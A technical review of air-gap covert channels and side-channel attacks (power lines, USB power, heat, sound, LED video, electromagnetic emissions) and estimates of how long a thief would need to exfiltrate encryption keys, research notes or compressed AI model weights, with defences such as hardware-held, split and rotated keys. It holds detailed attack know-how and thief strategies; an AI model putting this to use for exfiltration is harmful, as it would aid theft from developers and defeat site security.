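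A cage doesn't stop this channel, because the power cable passes through its wall and most power-line filters are designed for much higher frequencies. In *Your Noise, My Signal*, Shao, Islam and Ren argue that such attacks need a meter in the outlet or a tap on the cable, which somebody might find. They propose a less conspicuous channel based on the electrical switching noise of desktop computers. A probe is easier to hide in the floor's electrical panel than behind a computer, and the panel may be in a corridor or cupboard that is less well guarded than the computer room. An attacker who can get hardware into the site might do better by hiding a transmitter on the power cable, which MIRI expects could send several megabits per second.

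### Signalling with USB power

*SPECTER* describes a channel that uses the computer's control over its USB ports. Malware can suspend or disable a USB device and then wake it. If the device reacts visibly, each change can stand for a bit. The stolen data never appears in the USB data traffic, so a program that inspects file transfers won't find it.

The researchers tested three ways of receiving the signal:

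- A phone charging from the computer sees its power come and go. This gave 0.2 bit/s on a desktop computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and 0.25 bit/s on a Windows laptop. An app decoded the bits on an Android phone, while on an iPhone the researchers watched the charging symbol themselves.
- A person or camera can watch a USB device. A mouse whose light went out when the laptop disabled it gave 1 bit/s, and a webcam and a USB hub each gave 0.25 bit/s. A keyboard and a wireless-headset adapter didn't work, and none of the five devices worked on the Ubuntu computer.
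- A software-defined radio can pick up bursts from the switching. The antenna was touching the USB cable, and the researchers didn't test it at any distance.

All three need administrator rights on the computer, and a user might notice them. The mouse stops working whenever its light is off, and the computer may show notifications. In the tests, some phones repeatedly lit up or displayed the charging symbol, though a fully charged phone stayed dark. Malware would be harder to notice if it ran while nobody was at the desk, although somebody would have to leave a phone plugged in.

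The evidence is limited. The radio results are two short sequences of 6 and 48 bits, and the researchers report no error rates for any of the three methods. The channel also suits only the narrow set of sites that let people charge phones from sensitive computers but closely monitor data on the USB ports. Sites can prevent the phone version by banning personal devices near their computers.

### Heat

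Heat is the slowest of these channels. Guri (2015), in *BitWhisper*, placed two infected desktop computers up to 40 cm apart. One ran a heavy workload to warm the air around it, and the temperature sensors inside the other detected the change. The link carried only 1 to 8 bits an hour, because a computer takes many minutes to heat up and cool down and its sensors register only whole degrees.

The heat channel's advantages are that it needs no added hardware and works in both directions. People at air-gapped sites often have an isolated computer beside a connected one, so an attacker could use the connected computer to send short commands to the isolated one. In a demonstration, one computer sent its neighbour commands to aim and fire a toy USB rocket launcher.

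### Enough for a key

| Channel | Receiver | Measured speed | Time for a 256-bit key, sent once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODINI | Magnetic sensor | 40 bit/s within 5 cm; 1 bit/s at 1 m | 6 seconds; 4 minutes |
| MAGNETO | Phone | 5 bit/s within 3 cm; 0.2 bit/s at 10 cm | 51 seconds; 21 minutes |
| PowerHammer | Probe on the computer's cable | 1,000 bit/s (desktop); 100 bit/s (server) | 0.3 seconds; 3 seconds |
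| PowerHammer | Probe at the floor's panel | 3 bit/s without errors (desktop) | 85 seconds |
| SPECTER | Charging phone | 0.2–0.25 bit/s | 17–21 minutes |
| SPECTER | View of a USB mouse | 1 bit/s | 4 minutes |
| BitWhisper | Neighbouring computer | 1–8 bits an hour | 32 hours to 11 days |

Packet markings and error correction would lengthen these times, but every channel except BitWhisper could still plausibly deliver a key within an hour or so. *BeatCoin* (2018), on stealing private keys from cryptocurrency wallets on isolated computers, gives similar estimates of seconds or minutes through the power line and minutes through magnetic fields. In practice, BitWhisper is useful only for a short password or a command, because sending a key would require both computers to stay in place for more than a day with nothing else disturbing their temperature.

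It is uncertain how well these methods would work on an AI server. Its AI chips draw far more power than its main processor, so their ordinary work might drown out a signal from the processor. But malware that controlled the AI chips might produce a much stronger signal than any in these experiments. Even with a large improvement, these channels would be too slow to steal model weights. At PowerHammer's 1,000 bit/s, a 70-billion-parameter model would take almost 18 years to send.

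## Reading keys and weights without malware

Malware must vary a computer's workload to send data through magnetic fields or power lines. But a computer's power draw also varies without malware, because it depends on the data the chips are handling. An eavesdropper who measures this variation precisely enough can work out an encryption key from an uninfected machine. Researchers have recovered neural-network weights the same way, though so far only in small numbers.

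### Why power draw depends on data

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. Switching a bit takes a little current, while leaving it alone takes almost none. Replacing 00000000 with 11111111 switches eight bits, so the chip draws more current at that instant than if it had changed only the last digit. The number of bits that switch is the Hamming distance. A cruder measure, the Hamming weight, counts the 1s in the new value. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in simulated attacks on neural networks and found that predictions based on the Hamming distance consistently worked better.

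A computer's sound, light and radio emissions all vary with its power draw. Changing currents make its wires emit radio waves and its coils and capacitors whine. Many devices also connect the power LED directly to the supply line without an effective filter, so the LED's brightness changes very slightly with the voltage.

In *Optical Cryptanalysis* (2023), Nassi, Vayner and colleagues varied the supply voltage of two Raspberry Pi computers and two USB hubs. The devices' power LEDs followed the changes up to 500 kHz, the highest frequency tested. When one of the computers repeated different instructions, such as adding, multiplying or sleeping, each produced its own pattern of frequencies in the light. The pattern also changed with the numbers the computer multiplied. The LED of a USB hub plugged into the computer gave a stronger signal than the computer's own LED, so covering the computer's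 LED may not be enough to prevent the leak.

### How repeated measurements reveal a key bit

These variations are usually much smaller than the noise, but an eavesdropper can average out the noise by measuring many times. Suppose a chip combines a secret key bit with an input bit the eavesdropper knows, producing a 0 if the bits match and a 1 if they differ. Producing a 1 takes one unit more power than producing a 0, and each measurement contains random noise with a standard deviation of 10 units.

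The eavesdropper records many operations, sorts the measurements into a pile for input 0 and a pile for input 1, and compares the averages to find the key bit. If the key bit is 0, the result always equals the input, so the input-1 pile averages one unit higher. If the key bit is 1, the result is the opposite of the input, so the input-1 pile averages one unit lower.

With n measurements split evenly between the piles, the noise in the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 20/√n units.

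| Measurements | Noise in the difference | Chance of getting the key bit right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 units | 69% |
| 400 | 1 unit | 84% |
| 2,500 | 0.4 units | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 units | Over 99.9999% |

At 2,500 measurements per bit, a recovered 256-bit key would contain one or two errors on average, few enough to correct by trying combinations. If the noise were ten times stronger, the same accuracy would take 100 times as many measurements.

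Real chips handle several bits at once. In correlation power analysis, the attacker takes an eight-bit piece of the key, predicts the power draw that each of its 256 possible values would cause in every measurement, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the measurements. A 128-bit AES key has 16 such pieces, and because the attacker can solve them one at a time, he has to test only 4,096 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸. In a simulation without noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed fewer than ten traces, or recordings of the chip at work, to recover a whole AES key.

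### An RSA key from the sound of a laptop

RSA is a widely used encryption system whose private key comes from two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who learns one of them can calculate the other from public information. *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (Genkin, Shamir and Tromer, 2013) describes an attack that recovered 4,096-bit RSA keys from the whine of several laptop models, each within an hour. The attack worked with an ordinary phone beside the laptop and with a more sensitive microphone four metres away.

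An ordinary microphone records nothing above about 20 kHz, so it cannot pick up the individual steps of a processor that carries out billions a second. Genkin and colleagues solved this problem by choosing the encrypted messages that the laptop had to decrypt with GnuPG, a free encryption program. With a suitable message, a bit of the secret prime determined whether a calculation inside GnuPG produced mostly zeros. The program treats zeros differently, and it repeated the calculation thousands of times, so the bit's value affected the sound for several tenths of a second. The researchers worked out the bit from the sound and used it to choose the next message.

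An attacker could deliver the messages by email, because Enigmail, an add-on for the Thunderbird email program, decrypted incoming messages automatically if the user's passphrase was empty or still in memory. An air-gapped computer doesn't receive email, so the attacker would need another way to supply the messages, such as encrypted files that staff carry to it and open. The attack needs no malware, but the computer must keep decrypting messages that the attacker has designed.

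Two plausible defences made the attack easier. GnuPG's recently added protection against another side channel amplified the effect the researchers were listening for. Running extra work on another processor core lowered the frequency of the useful sound, which made it easier to record. When the paper came out, GnuPG's developers released a version that resisted the attack, but an eavesdropper could still tell by sound which of several RSA keys the computer was using.

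A Faraday cage may not stop this channel, because its perforated ventilation panels block radio but let sound through. The researchers also found the same signal in the voltage of the laptop's metal parts. They could measure it by touching the case with a bare hand, or from the far end of a video, USB or network cable.

### Keys from video of a power light

Nassi, Iluz and colleagues, in *Video-Based Cryptanalysis* (2023), used an ordinary video camera instead of a microphone. At 60 frames a second, a camera normally takes far too few readings to follow an encryption program. But its rolling shutter exposes each frame row by row, so if the attacker zooms in until the LED fills the picture, every row gives a separate reading. An iPhone 13 Pro Max can take about 60,000 readings a second this way.

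The readings have gaps between frames. To measure the gaps, the researchers filmed an LED that switched on or off every 250 microseconds. One frame showed 39 changes, so the camera took 9.75 milliseconds to scan it. At 60 frames a second, a new frame starts every 16.7 milliseconds, so the camera missed about 7 milliseconds between frames. The attacks therefore used the LED mainly to time each encryption operation. Because of flaws in the software, those times revealed information about the key.

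In the first attack, researchers used a hijacked security camera to film the power LED of a smart-card reader from 16 metres away, through double glazing. The LED changed colour slightly whenever the card was working. From the footage, the researchers recovered the card's 256-bit key for ECDSA, a common digital signature method. The card had a flaw called Minerva, made public in 2019, that made its signing time depend slightly on secret numbers.

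*Hackers can steal cryptographic keys by video-recording power LEDs 60 feet away*, an Ars Technica report reposted by Ben-Gurion University, describes some demanding conditions for the attack. The camera had to record for 65 minutes while the card signed continuously. The room lights had to be off when the camera was 16 metres away, but could stay on at about two metres. A card used at a door wouldn't sign for an hour, but a card that stays in a server and signs requests all day might meet these conditions.

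The second attack recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung Galaxy S8 phone by using an iPhone 13 Pro Max to film the power LED on a pair of speakers from close by. The speakers drew power from the same USB hub that was charging the phone. The phone ran SIKE, a proposed encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, and the attack relied on Hertzbleed, a flaw made public in 2022. For certain inputs, one value of a key bit makes SIKE's calculation repeatedly produce zeros, so the processor uses less power, runs faster and finishes sooner. The attack was never a practical threat to Samsung's customers. Samsung said that its devices don't use SIKE, and mathematicians had already found a way to break SIKE with a single ordinary computer.

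Nassi and colleagues explain on the project's website that both flaws are in the encryption software and that updating it prevents both attacks. The LED only makes the flaws visible from a distance. They found six card readers from five manufacturers that leaked this way. Manufacturers could also add a capacitor to smooth the LED's power supply.

*Optical Cryptanalysis*, by many of the same researchers, used a light sensor instead of a camera, with a telescope for longer distances. It recovered RSA, ECDSA and SIKE keys from up to 25 metres away. The RSA key came from a Raspberry Pi running an old version of GnuPG that still had the flaw Genkin and colleagues had exploited through sound. A single software flaw can therefore expose a key through several kinds of emission, and fixing it protects against all of them.

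There is less evidence about the newest consumer devices. The 2025 smartphone paper *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* lists an earlier attack that recovered a secret key from an iPhone 4. But for newer phones, including the iPhone 14 Pro and Galaxy S25, it lists only forensic work that did not target encryption.

### From keys to neural networks

A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. An eavesdropper who knows the inputs can attack a weight in much the same way as a piece of a key, by trying each possible value, predicting how the running total would change, and comparing the predictions with the measured signal. Once the first weight is known, the eavesdropper can calculate the running total that the second weight adds to, and so on through the network.

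CSI-NN, a 2019 attack by Batina and colleagues, introduced this approach. It used the electromagnetic emissions of microcontrollers, the simple processors inside household devices, to recover the architecture (the number, type and size of layers) and weights of small neural networks running on them.

BarraCUDA (2025) extended the approach to a graphics processor, or GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models. It targeted the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the attacker holds a probe next to the GPU, already knows the network's architecture and chooses its inputs. Recording about 15 million traces took ten days.

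*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer traces on a newer chip, the Jetson Orin Nano. The attack targeted the chip's Tensor Cores, circuits specialised for the matrix multiplications that large models depend on. A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32 threads, many of which use the same weight at the same moment with different inputs. BarraCUDA predicted the power draw of one thread, so the other threads only added noise. Kraken predicted the combined draw of the threads that used the same weight, which turned much of that noise into signal. A network also uses each weight repeatedly, for example as it scans different parts of a picture, and combining two or three of these moments helped further. About 10,000 traces were enough for one weight.

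The same researchers also made a first attempt to read a language model's weights from a distance. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful GPU for home computers, and placed an antenna 100 cm from the chip, behind glass. In each of three parts of the model, they assumed that the attacker knew seven weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first in one part, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting this leak is not yet practical, and that metal shielding would stop it at this distance.

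| Attack | Chip | Distance | Traces | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano GPU | Probe next to the GPU | About 15 million | Weights in the first layers of a network with random weights |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano GPU | Probe at the chip | 100,000–300,000 on average | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network |
| Kraken | RTX 4090 GPU | 100 cm, through glass | 2 million | Single weights, or a short list of candidates, when seven others were known |

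Architecture is easier to recover than weights because a whole layer produces a longer and stronger signal than a single multiplication. Horvath and colleagues could use the RTX 4090's emissions to count the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model generated, since each token caused a separate burst of activity. Other researchers had already identified the architecture of image-processing networks from a distance.

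Results on specialised AI chips show a similar difference. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack that revealed the architecture of a network running on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. Another attack recovered weights from the first two layers of a network on a highly parallel chip, but only for the simplest filters, those with one input and one output channel.

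### Could an eavesdropper recover a whole large model?

Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, argued in April 2026 that no existing side channel can "scalably and predictably" recover the weights of a model with billions of them. His article appeared in Computer Architecture Today, a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's computer-architecture group. The claim covers both physical emanations and attacks by software running on the same computer as the model. Rakin calls direct recovery ambitious and perhaps impossible.

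Rakin thinks a thief should instead aim for a copy that behaves like the original. Rough information about the weights, such as their signs or how many are zero, could help the thief train one. The thief would probably also need some of the original training data, which Rakin doubts the thief would have.

Rakin's post is an opinion piece with no new measurements. The best test of its claim came in November 2026, when Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who could observe the predicted leakage without noise. The attacker knew the architecture and tried to recover every layer of several trained image classifiers.

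| Target | Layers | Size | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10, for an exact copy |
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000, for a copy as accurate as the original |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000, for a copy as accurate as the original |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are about the same size, so the difference between them comes mostly from depth. Within VGG-11, the attack needed 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

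The main reason is that deeper layers receive less varied data. A classifier discards details as it processes a picture, so very different pictures can produce similar numbers in its later layers, including many zeros. A weight that always multiplies zero never affects the power draw. Encryption instead scrambles the data more at each step, which gives the attacker plenty of variety.

Rounding makes exact recovery even harder. The classifiers used 16-bit numbers, which are spaced about 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16. If the running total is 8 and the next product is 0.0030 or 0.0031, the chip rounds the new total to 8 either way. Two slightly different weights can therefore leave the same trace, and repeating the measurement with the same input won't distinguish them. Even 150,000 noise-free traces did not give an exact copy of the small classifier.

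But a thief rarely needs an exact copy. Rounding also hides small errors in the stolen weights, so 5,000 traces were enough to make a copy of the small classifier that matched the original's 84% accuracy. Even a partial theft was useful, because keeping the recovered layers and retraining the rest took much less training data than starting from scratch. These results support Rakin's view that a working copy is the more realistic goal.

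Realistic noise largely defeated the attack. Qaiss and colleagues set the noise level by adjusting their simulation until it matched BarraCUDA's results. For this comparison, they used random weights, as BarraCUDA had, and gave the attacker the correct earlier weights at each step. Under those conditions, the simulated attack recovered 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second. When the network was trained and the attacker was not given the earlier weights, the attack recovered only 34% of the first layer and under 2% of the second from 12 million traces.

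These results may make the attack look harder than it is. The noise level comes from BarraCUDA, while Kraken gets much more information from each trace. Qaiss and colleagues also tested only 16-bit floating-point numbers, and they acknowledge that networks using whole numbers may be easier to attack. Kraken's 288 weights were eight-bit whole numbers.

But a large model would need far more traces. ResNet-18 has ten more layers than VGG-11 and needs at least ten times as many traces. If every further ten layers had the same effect, a model with 96 layers, such as GPT-3, would need about 6 trillion traces even without noise. Recording them at BarraCUDA's rate of 1.5 million a day would take more than 11,000 years. This extrapolation is very rough, since language models differ from image classifiers and an attacker might record much faster, but the estimate would have to be thousands of times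 too high for the attack to be practical.

Horvath and colleagues see computing power as the main obstacle to recovering a whole model, but its cost alone might not stop a government. Qaiss and colleagues' attempt on ResNet-18 cost just over $5,000. At the same cost per weight, an attempt on a model with 70 billion weights would cost about $32 million. But the cost would be far higher for a deep model, because it also rises with the number of traces.

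Rakin's claim therefore holds for all the methods published so far, although nobody has proved that a better one is impossible. It may not hold for models adapted from public ones. LoRA, a common technique for adapting models, trains only a small set of additional weights, and Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief would need to recover only those. This shortcut doesn't work against a developer that keeps its whole model secret. An eavesdropper close enough to measure such a developer's chips would do better to look for the key that protects the weights.

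### Strengthening a leak with an injected signal

All these attackers relied on the signal the device gave off on its own. In *InjectEave*, presented at USENIX Security 2026, researchers from two universities in Hong Kong and Guangzhou strengthened the signal by aiming a radio wave at the device. The NSA's old codename TEAPOT covered signals provoked in this way.

Audio signals and other slow changes in current hardly radiate on their own. Beckendorf (2026) explains in *Reviving TEMPEST Attacks With An Injected Signal* that the attacker transmits a radio wave at a frequency at which the device's internal wires work well as antennas. Components such as amplifiers and power converters then mix this wave with the device's own signal. If the signal is a 1 kHz tone, for example, the mixing produces new waves 1 kHz above and below the radio wave's frequency. These escape easily, and a receiver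 can recover the tone from them.

TechSpot's *Researchers found a way to eavesdrop on headphones from 30 meters away* (2026) reports that the team tested 11 products: headphones and earphones, an internet desk phone, smart lamps and smart fans. The team recovered understandable speech from the audio devices and could tell when the lamps and fans were in use. The range was usually one to six metres, including through walls, and reached 30 metres for headphones when the team amplified the injected signal.

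None of the targets was a computer handling encryption keys or a chip running an AI model. But computers do contain power converters, and Genkin and colleagues showed that slow changes in a laptop's power draw can reveal a key. An injected signal might therefore make such changes readable from further away. The attacker would have to transmit continuously, however, and a site could detect this by monitoring for unexpected radio signals.

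## How long it would take to steal a key or a model

The covert channels in these experiments range from a few bits an hour to 8.1 Mbit/s, and the files a thief might want range from 256 bits to many trillions. The shortest time a theft can take is

t = size / rate

where the size is in bits and the rate in bits per second. A research note of 100 KB holds 800,000 bits, so a channel of 1 kbit/s needs 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to send it.

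| What the thief sends | Size in bits | 1 kbit/s | 300 kbit/s | 2 Mbit/s | 8.1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 256 | 0.26 s | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |
| Research note, 100 KB | 800,000 | 13 min | 2.7 s | 0.4 s | 0.1 s |
| 70 billion parameters at 8 bits | 560 billion | 18 years | 22 days | 3.2 days | 19 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 8 trillion | 254 years | 309 days | 46 days | 11 days |
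| 1 trillion parameters at 1 bit | 1 trillion | 32 years | 39 days | 5.8 days | 34 hours |

The four speeds are those of PowerHammer, BitJabber, TrojPix's 10 MB file transfer and TrojPix's peak, which Zhang and colleagues measured at 20 metres.

All these times are for a link that never breaks, that nobody detects, and that runs without error correction or pauses. TrojPix stops whenever somebody uses the computer, so on a workstation in use for eight hours every day, 46 days would become 69. Malware on several computers could send different parts of the data at the same time, and ten transmitters at 300 kbit/s each would cut 309 days to 31. But the receiver would have to separate their signals, and none of the experiments tested that.

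A trillion parameters is a realistic size for a model. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) gives sizes of roughly 750 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters for recent openly released models. These are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. They use 32 to 104 billion parameters per token, but a thief needs all of the experts because different tokens use different ones. At 8 bits per parameter, the largest model would take 32 days to transmit at TrojPix's peak speed.

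Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a very fast leak ends before anyone can intervene, while one that lasts days or weeks gives a security team time to find it. A leak over months or years may deliver a model that is no longer valuable. By that standard, 1 kbit/s is useless for stealing large models and 300 kbit/s is marginal for the largest. A key or a research note leaks too quickly for anyone to react, even at the slowest speed in the table.

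### Compressing the weights first

A thief can shorten the transmission by shrinking the file. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each weight, but models can work with much less precision. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values. Two bits allow four values, and a group of weights shares a scale factor that sets how large those values are. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) describes a format in which 128 weights share one 16-bit scale factor, so each weight takes up 2 + 16/128 = 2.125 bits.

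Most compression research serves people who want to run models cheaply. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who run models on their own computers now routinely use 2 to 3 bits per parameter. Some developers also release large models in compact form, such as Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters that comes as a 4-bit file of about 595 GB. Sending that file at 2 Mbit/s would take about 28 days, compared with 46 days at 8 bits per parameter.

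A thief can compress a model more than a company serving it to customers can, because the thief can repair some of the damage by retraining. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed the model and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in its original training. They then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

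Compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, the model scored 54.9, against 56.5 for the original. Random weights with the same retraining scored 25.6, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights. At 0.58 bits per parameter, the score fell to 48.4.

The result for a model with 7 billion parameters was much weaker. It scored 48.5 at 1.52 bits, against 70.5 uncompressed. Counting only the points above guessing, the larger model kept about half of its score, while the smaller one kept about 95%. Brown and colleagues retrained the larger model on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller one, which may explain much of the difference. They didn't test it with more retraining, so it is unclear whether a larger model could keep as much of its score at around 1 bit.

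MMLU may also understate the damage. At 1.15 bits, the smaller model's loss (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, roughly as if it had to choose each token from 50% more candidates.

Sukthanker and Cameron found that standard tests can miss large losses in reasoning. When they left steps out of their compression method, a 1.7-billion-parameter model still averaged between 53.7 and 54.8 on seven question-answering tests, but its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 43 to between 28 and 37. A good MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a stolen model could still do long technical work after compression.

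The evidence at 2 to 3 bits per weight is better and includes reasoning tests and much larger models. Sukthanker and Cameron cut a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB, and its score on the mathematics problems fell only from 97.5 to 94.8. In *RTAQ* (2026), two models with 35 and 80 billion parameters kept 97.7% of their average accuracy at close to 2 bits per expert weight.

Lee and colleagues compared three ways of compressing the experts in Kimi-K2.5 to between 2.13 and 2.75 bits per weight. The compressed models kept 94% to 98% of the original's score on general tests. The method that did best on those tests deleted half of the experts and kept the rest at about 4 bits. Lee and colleagues' own version, at 2.75 bits, kept 91% of the original's score on harder reasoning tests. It scored 76.5% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 89.5% for the original.

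| Model | Bits per parameter | Test | Compressed | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters (Brown) | 1.15 | MMLU | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| 7 billion (Brown) | 1.52 | MMLU | 48.5 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion (Brown) | 3.01 | MMLU | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| 14 billion (ThinkBit) | About 2 | Mathematics problems | 94.8 | 97.5 |
| 1 trillion (Lee) | 2.75, experts only | Three reasoning tests | 85.8 | 93.8 |

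If every weight took 2.75 bits, a trillion-parameter model would take 106 days to send at 300 kbit/s, 16 days at 2 Mbit/s and 4 days at 8.1 Mbit/s. At 1 kbit/s it would still take 87 years.

Sending such a model at 1 bit per parameter, as in the last row of the first table, is more speculative. Dadgarnia and colleagues credit an earlier method, QMoE, with compressing a model at the trillion-parameter scale to below 1 bit per parameter, so the file size is achievable. It is less clear how much of its ability a modern reasoning model would keep. *ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer method at about 1 bit, but only on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) describes the loss of accuracy at very low precision as an "actively debated question".

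Brown and colleagues go further and suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter. The file would then be 875 MB, and a 300 kbit/s channel could send it in six and a half hours. Their estimate is an extrapolation. They measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not test the compressed model on any task. They also suspect that larger models are easier to compress, but their evidence for this is the same kind of measurement.

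### The chance of escaping detection

A shorter transmission also gives defenders less time to notice it. If they have the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, independently of other days, the chance that it goes unnoticed for T days is

(1 − p)^T

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance each day that the theft is stopped. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes 309 days to send at 300 kbit/s, so the thief's chance of finishing is 0.999³⁰⁹, or about 73%. If the daily chance of being stopped were 1%, the thief's chance of finishing would be under 5%. Compressing the model to 2.75 bits per parameter would shorten the transmission to 106 days and raise that figure to 34%.

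| Length of transmission | p = 0.1% a day | p = 1% a day | p = 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 99% | 89% | 56% |
| 46 days | 95% | 63% | 9% |
| 106 days | 90% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 309 days | 73% | 4.5% | Practically zero |

The result depends almost entirely on p, and nobody has measured p for a covert channel across an air gap. Brown and colleagues call their value of p highly situational. They chose it for a different kind of theft, in which malware on an internet-connected server hides the weights in a chatbot's answers to fake accounts. Under their assumptions, 200,000 accounts that receive only text could carry at most about 56 kbit/s of hidden data, less than a fifth of BitJabber's record.

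At an air-gapped site, the daily risk would come from staff who find the receiver, software that finds the malware, or equipment that detects the signal. This risk is unlikely to be constant. A site without radio monitoring may miss a transmission for a year, then find it within hours of starting to monitor. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that their model ignores any increase in risk when the thief is more active. Malware that transmits around the clock finishes sooner but gives defenders more to notice each day.

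### When only the key has to cross

A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights only needs to get the key across the air gap. Organisations keep backups in other buildings in case of fire, and send drives away for repair or disposal. They may guard these copies less carefully than the originals because nobody can read them without the key. Rinberg and colleagues mention stolen backups as one route to a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways around access controls.

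A 256-bit key is about 31 billion times smaller than a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, and almost every channel can send the key in under half an hour. Even if defenders had a 5% chance per day of noticing, a half-hour transmission would escape detection about 99.9% of the time. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system, can't be strict enough to stop 256 bits and still let the system do useful work.

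The thief can also steal the encrypted model and its key in either order, even years apart. Someone who steals an encrypted backup today could decrypt it if the key leaks next year, and the loss would matter if the model was still worth having. Encrypting each part of the model with a different key would barely slow the thief down, because a thousand 256-bit keys would take just over four minutes to transmit at 1 kbit/s.

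How the developer stores and uses its keys matters more. The main options are to keep them in special hardware, split them or change them regularly.

**Hardware-held keys.** A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it internally without releasing it to the computer. Malware on the server can use the module to decrypt data, but it can't read the key to send it. To steal the model, the malware would have to send the decrypted weights, which takes days or years instead of the seconds needed to send a key.

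This protection is easy to lose. A small module is usually too slow to decrypt hundreds of gigabytes, so many systems use it only to unlock a second key, which the server holds in memory and uses to decrypt the weights. That second key is just as short as the first. To protect it, the processor that decrypts the weights must keep it out of reach of other software, for example inside the AI chip.

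A key held in hardware can still leak through a side channel whenever the hardware uses it, as happened with the smart card that Nassi and colleagues attacked.

A developer can split a key into shares that individually reveal nothing about it. In the simplest scheme, one share is a random 256-bit number, and the other records where the key's bits differ from it. Someone with only one share would still face 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Other schemes require, for example, any three of five shares, so the owner can still recover the key after losing one.

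Splitting a key into three shares hardly changes the transmission time, since the shares total only 768 bits, but it forces the thief to break into several machines or win over several people. If each break-in had an independent 10% chance of success, the thief would have a 0.1% chance of getting all three shares. In practice, the same flaw or administrator may expose several shares. Splitting also helps little if one computer reassembles the key every time it loads the model, because malware there can wait for the key and copy it. Some cryptographic methods let the holders of the shares decrypt a file jointly without reassembling the key.

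Key rotation, which means replacing a key at regular intervals, limits how much data any one key can unlock. The developer has to re-encrypt the weights with the new key and destroy copies that still use the old one. The old key will always open a copy that the thief already has.

Rotation therefore works best against side channels that need to observe the same key for a long time. If an eavesdropper needs an hour of recordings and the key changes every ten minutes, the attack may fail. Rotation works less well against malware on a covert channel, because the malware can copy the key in an instant and keep sending the copy after the developer has replaced it. But the thief then also needs a file encrypted with that key, which is harder to get if the developer uses a separate key for each backup.

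### Research secrets

An AI developer has other small but valuable secrets, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. These are new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new architecture, a method of selecting training data or a way to run a model faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who stole them could save years of work.

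The RAND researchers consider these insights "far harder to contain" than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Insights also lack what the researchers call a natural "size defense", because some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to explain in a casual conversation.

| Secret | Assumed size | At 15 bit/s | At 1 kbit/s |
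|---|---|---|---|
| A few lines of pseudocode | 500 characters | 4 minutes | 4 seconds |
| A research note | 100 KB | 15 hours | 13 minutes |
| A training program of 50,000 lines | 2 MB | 12 days | 4.4 hours |

Compression would shorten these times further. Text usually compresses well, but *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that model weights are generally harder to compress.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "low-bandwidth channels" to mean brief conversations, screens that somebody can see and short written descriptions. The same reasoning applies to a blinking light or a memory bus, since a channel far too slow to send weights can send a page of text within minutes. So a computer that never holds the weights may still need protection if researchers use it to write or read about their methods.

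Finding the right secret may be harder than sending it. Malware can easily recognise a file of model weights by its size, but a valuable research note looks much like thousands of worthless ones, and the attacker usually can't send new instructions across the air gap. If the malware sent every document it found, a gigabyte of text would take three months at 1 kbit/s. Malware also can't copy some insights, because they exist only in researchers' heads.

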